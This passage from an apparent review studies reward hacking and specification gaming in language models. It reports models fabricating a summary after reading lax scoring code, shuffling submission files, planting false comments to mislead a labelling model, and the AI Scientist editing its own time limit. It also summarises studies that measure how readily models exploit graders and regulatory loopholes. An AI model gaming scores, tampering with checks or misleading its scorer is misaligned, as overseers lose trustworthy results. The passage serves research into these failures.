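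In a Minecraft experiment from the same collection, a model with more relevant knowledge avoided an exploit that a more broadly trained model used. Both had learned from recordings of human play, and researchers then rewarded them for crafting items. A glitch could make a useless item appear in the inventory without anyone crafting it, and the reward still counted it. The broadly trained model exploited the glitch and never learned to make a simple pickaxe. The specialized version, which had trained on the first few minutes of human games, where people constantly craft things properly, avoided the glitch. The researchers think it was simply more likely to try the intended method.

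### Exploits after reasoning training

When a finished model works on a task, no outside process selects high-scoring versions of it and produces new ones from them. If the model exploits the task within a few attempts, it must be using something it learned earlier or working out the exploit during those attempts.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures specification gaming in eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, the model has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, which checked little more than the format, and invented a summary of the missing article. Every model tested exploited most of the settings at least occasionally. Grok 4 did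 so most often, and two Claude models least often.

To see what training contributes, the researchers compared four pairs of models from DeepSeek, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. The second model in each pair was the first after reinforcement learning on reasoning, mostly with problems whose answers a program can check. In all four pairs, the second model exploited the settings more often than the first, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. A 170% increase, for example, would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. Averaged over the pairs, the increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

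Some of this is added competence. The models often struggled with the data-entry task before the extra training, and a model that can't get through a task can't exploit it. The researchers also made the exploits easy to carry out, even telling the models in one multiple-choice test which wrong answer would score highest. The exploit rates therefore measure how readily a model uses an exploit more than its ability to find difficult ones.

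More reasoning had only a weak effect on how often models exploited. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort exploited more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and each model had at least one setting where the rate fell. The two Claude models exploited at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it, so they didn't need step-by-step reasoning to find their exploits.

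*Frontis-MA1* (2026) shows how a habit of using exploits might begin. During reinforcement learning on difficult machine-learning tasks, its models, especially the smaller ones, learned to shuffle the sample submission file and hand it in. The reward quickly levelled off at a very low value. A small model almost never solves such a task by chance, but it can shuffle a file every time, so training reinforces the exploit much more often. The developers then had another model inspect the code first and subtract half a point for an exploit.

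### Planted exploits

Researchers usually have to read transcripts to decide whether a model has used an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* avoids this by planting exploits in text games and having a program record whether the model uses them. The games come with a mock file system, which may contain the solution to the puzzle, source code with a usable bug, or a file that controls what the opponent sees.

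Five models played the word game Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, the rate of exploitation rose steadily with difficulty. The planted exploits were available at every level, so the rise probably came from the shrinking chance of winning by ordinary play. Harder versions of the two puzzles may also last longer, which gives a model more turns to find an exploit. This explanation works less well for Wordle, because its harder versions allowed fewer guesses. Explicitly forbidding exploits reduced their use but did not eliminate it.

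In the runs where models kept a memory of earlier games, a model that had needed several games to find an exploit almost always used it again afterwards. The researchers call exploits "addictive" for this reason. A simpler explanation is that the location of the solution file was already in the model's memory, so reusing the exploit required no search.

A larger comparison of 12 models found little relation between skill and exploitation. Without exploits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won most often (58% of games) and the small open model Gemma 4 won least often (40%), but both used an exploit in about 9% of runs. A model's use of one exploit also did not predict its use of another. GPT-5.4 mini used the planted bugs in 40% of runs and never used the other exploits, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bugs in only 8% of runs but read its opponent's instructions in 34%.

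### Searching over prompts

A search can also find exploits by changing a model's instructions rather than the model itself. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested one such method, GEPA. It runs a model on some tasks with a set of instructions, then shows the answers and their scores to a second, stronger model, which tries to improve the instructions. If the new instructions score higher on the same tasks, GEPA adds them to a pool from which it develops later versions.

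Each of the three test environments had a flawed reward. In one, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticize its own answer. The grader read the criticism along with the answer, so leaving out the criticism could raise the score.

Reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many runs of the first model as GEPA did before its results stopped improving, but in two of the three environments it ended with a higher reward than any prompt achieved. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that a few large changes to a prompt's wording explore less thoroughly than many small changes to a model's weights.

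The savings don't show that the search found exploits without help. The stronger models seemed to avoid recommending exploits, so in most runs the researchers explicitly asked for them. In calculating the savings, the researchers also counted only runs of the weaker model, although the stronger model did much of the searching by reading the scores and proposing the changes.

The experiment shows that the search put the exploit in the text, since the weaker model's weights never changed. When another model deleted the sentences that described the exploit, the exploit rate fell and performance on the intended goal improved.

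### Three routes to an exploit

A language model can find an exploit through many scored attempts, through habits learned in earlier training, or through reasoning that needs only a few attempts. Classical optimizers had only the first method. AlphaEvolve combines all three because it selects among thousands of proposals from a model that was trained on code and can reason about the task.

Most of the recent studies can rule out one route but can't separate the other two. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave their models too few attempts for a long search, but they say they can't tell whether reasoning training had reinforced particular exploits or just taught a style of reasoning that leads to them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* can count the games a model plays before its first exploit. Its files are new to the model, so the model can't have memorized their contents, but it may have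 learned from earlier training that searching files is useful. Biddulph and Carroll held one model's habits fixed but still relied on another model's training and reasoning.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, come closest to a direct comparison. They turned 32 real regulations with known loopholes into simulated environments, after removing the amendments that had closed the loopholes. They added 20 invented regulations, and another 20 that moved the invented ones into fictional worlds. A model read the rules and the scoring scheme and proposed strategies, without any instruction to look for loopholes. Four methods each got the same number of proposals:

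- Best-of-n sampled all of them from the unchanged model in one pass.
- Iterated prompting also left the model unchanged, but told it which loopholes it had already used and could not use again.
- Evolved prompting bred new proposals from earlier ones.
- Reinforcement learning updated the model's weights and also banned each loophole once the model had used it.

The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

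| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Iterated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolved prompting | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations. But the unchanged model found more than half of those loopholes by sampling alone, so its earlier training mattered more than the new search. Its training data may have described some of the loopholes, since they are publicly documented. In the fictional worlds, where names and settings were new, best-of-n beat reinforcement learning by more than eight points. At this budget, updating the weights was not generally the better way to find loopholes.

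A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with working exploits and one with the exploits closed. Both copies would then face new planted exploits, with between one and several hundred attempts. If both were equally good at finding the exploits on the first attempt, reasoning would be the better explanation. If only the copy trained with working exploits did well, the exploits would have come from habit. If both copies' success rates started near zero and rose with the number of attempts, that would point to search.

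### Is training just stored search?

One could reply that search and reasoning are not really distinct. Training tries an enormous number of outputs and reinforces the ones that score well, so a model that finds an exploit on its first attempt is using the results of an earlier search. The model seems to need little search only because people don't count the attempts made during training.

There is some evidence for this. The coding model that Beigi and colleagues retrained on sound tests returned to its old exploits far sooner than it had first found them. Liu and colleagues found that the results of a search can also help in other environments. They trained a model only on the real regulations and tested it on the other two sets. Its best saved version found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes than models trained directly on those sets. Choosing the best of several versions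 probably overstates the advantage.

The reply is right about where the ability comes from, and this matters for measuring efficiency. Chollet's formula, for instance, would count the earlier training against the model. But what a model stores from that training might be a particular exploit, such as an object that compares as equal to everything, which helps only where the same flaw exists. Or it might be a method, such as reading the scoring code to see what it fails to check, which also works on flaws that didn't exist during training. The more kinds of environment a method works in, the closer it comes to general capability. So although training is a search, that doesn't make its product as narrow as an evolved brake controller.

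### Manipulating the scorer

In 2022, Gao and colleagues wrote that their language models were not powerful enough to actively manipulate the reward model, and that the curves they had fitted to their results might not hold for models that were. Their models raised the score by drifting towards answers that the reward model happened to overrate. A language model at OpenAI did the same when its developers accidentally trained it too hard to produce positive text, and according to Dharna and colleagues, it steered every story towards a wedding party.

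Since then, systems have also changed what the scorer measures or reads. FunSearch altered the stored answer, and an AlphaEvolve program redefined the length of a list. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that falsely described its simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second copied those descriptions into its labels. The exploit stopped when the researchers hid the comments from the labeller. The AI Scientist, an automated research system, reached a two-hour limit on its experiments and edited the code to allow four hours.

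Greater power is only part of the explanation. The models Gao and colleagues studied submitted an answer and received a score, and had no access to the code or memory that produced the score. FunSearch had that access, although its models were simple. An optimizer can tamper with its scorer only if it has a way to reach it, and developers now routinely let models write and run code. Nobody in these cases plotted performance on the intended goal against the amount of optimization, so we can't tell from them whether the 2022 curves break down.

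### Do the new exploits differ in kind?

Some researchers think the exploits of recent models are a different phenomenon from the classical ones and may need a different name. They point out that older exploits came out of training in one environment and rarely carried over to another. Learning to circle a lagoon in CoastRunners, for example, would not help an agent cheat at Q*bert. Some also object to using the term "specification gaming" when a trained model deletes a test during ordinary use, because no objective is scoring the result at that point.

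The evidence on transfer partly supports them. Reasoning training, mostly in mathematics and programming, also made models exploit customer-service and sales tasks more often. But the effect was much smaller than in programming, and the planted exploits show that a model may use one kind of flaw constantly and ignore another. Classical exploits sometimes transferred too. The program trained to beat KataGo also won a few games against other Go programs that it had not encountered in training.

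The exploits have changed less than the way systems find them. Tampering with a stored answer, returning a value of the wrong type and satisfying a check without doing the work all have close counterparts among the classical cases. But each classical search had to start again in every new environment, with no information about where the flaws might be, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 went directly to the scoring file.
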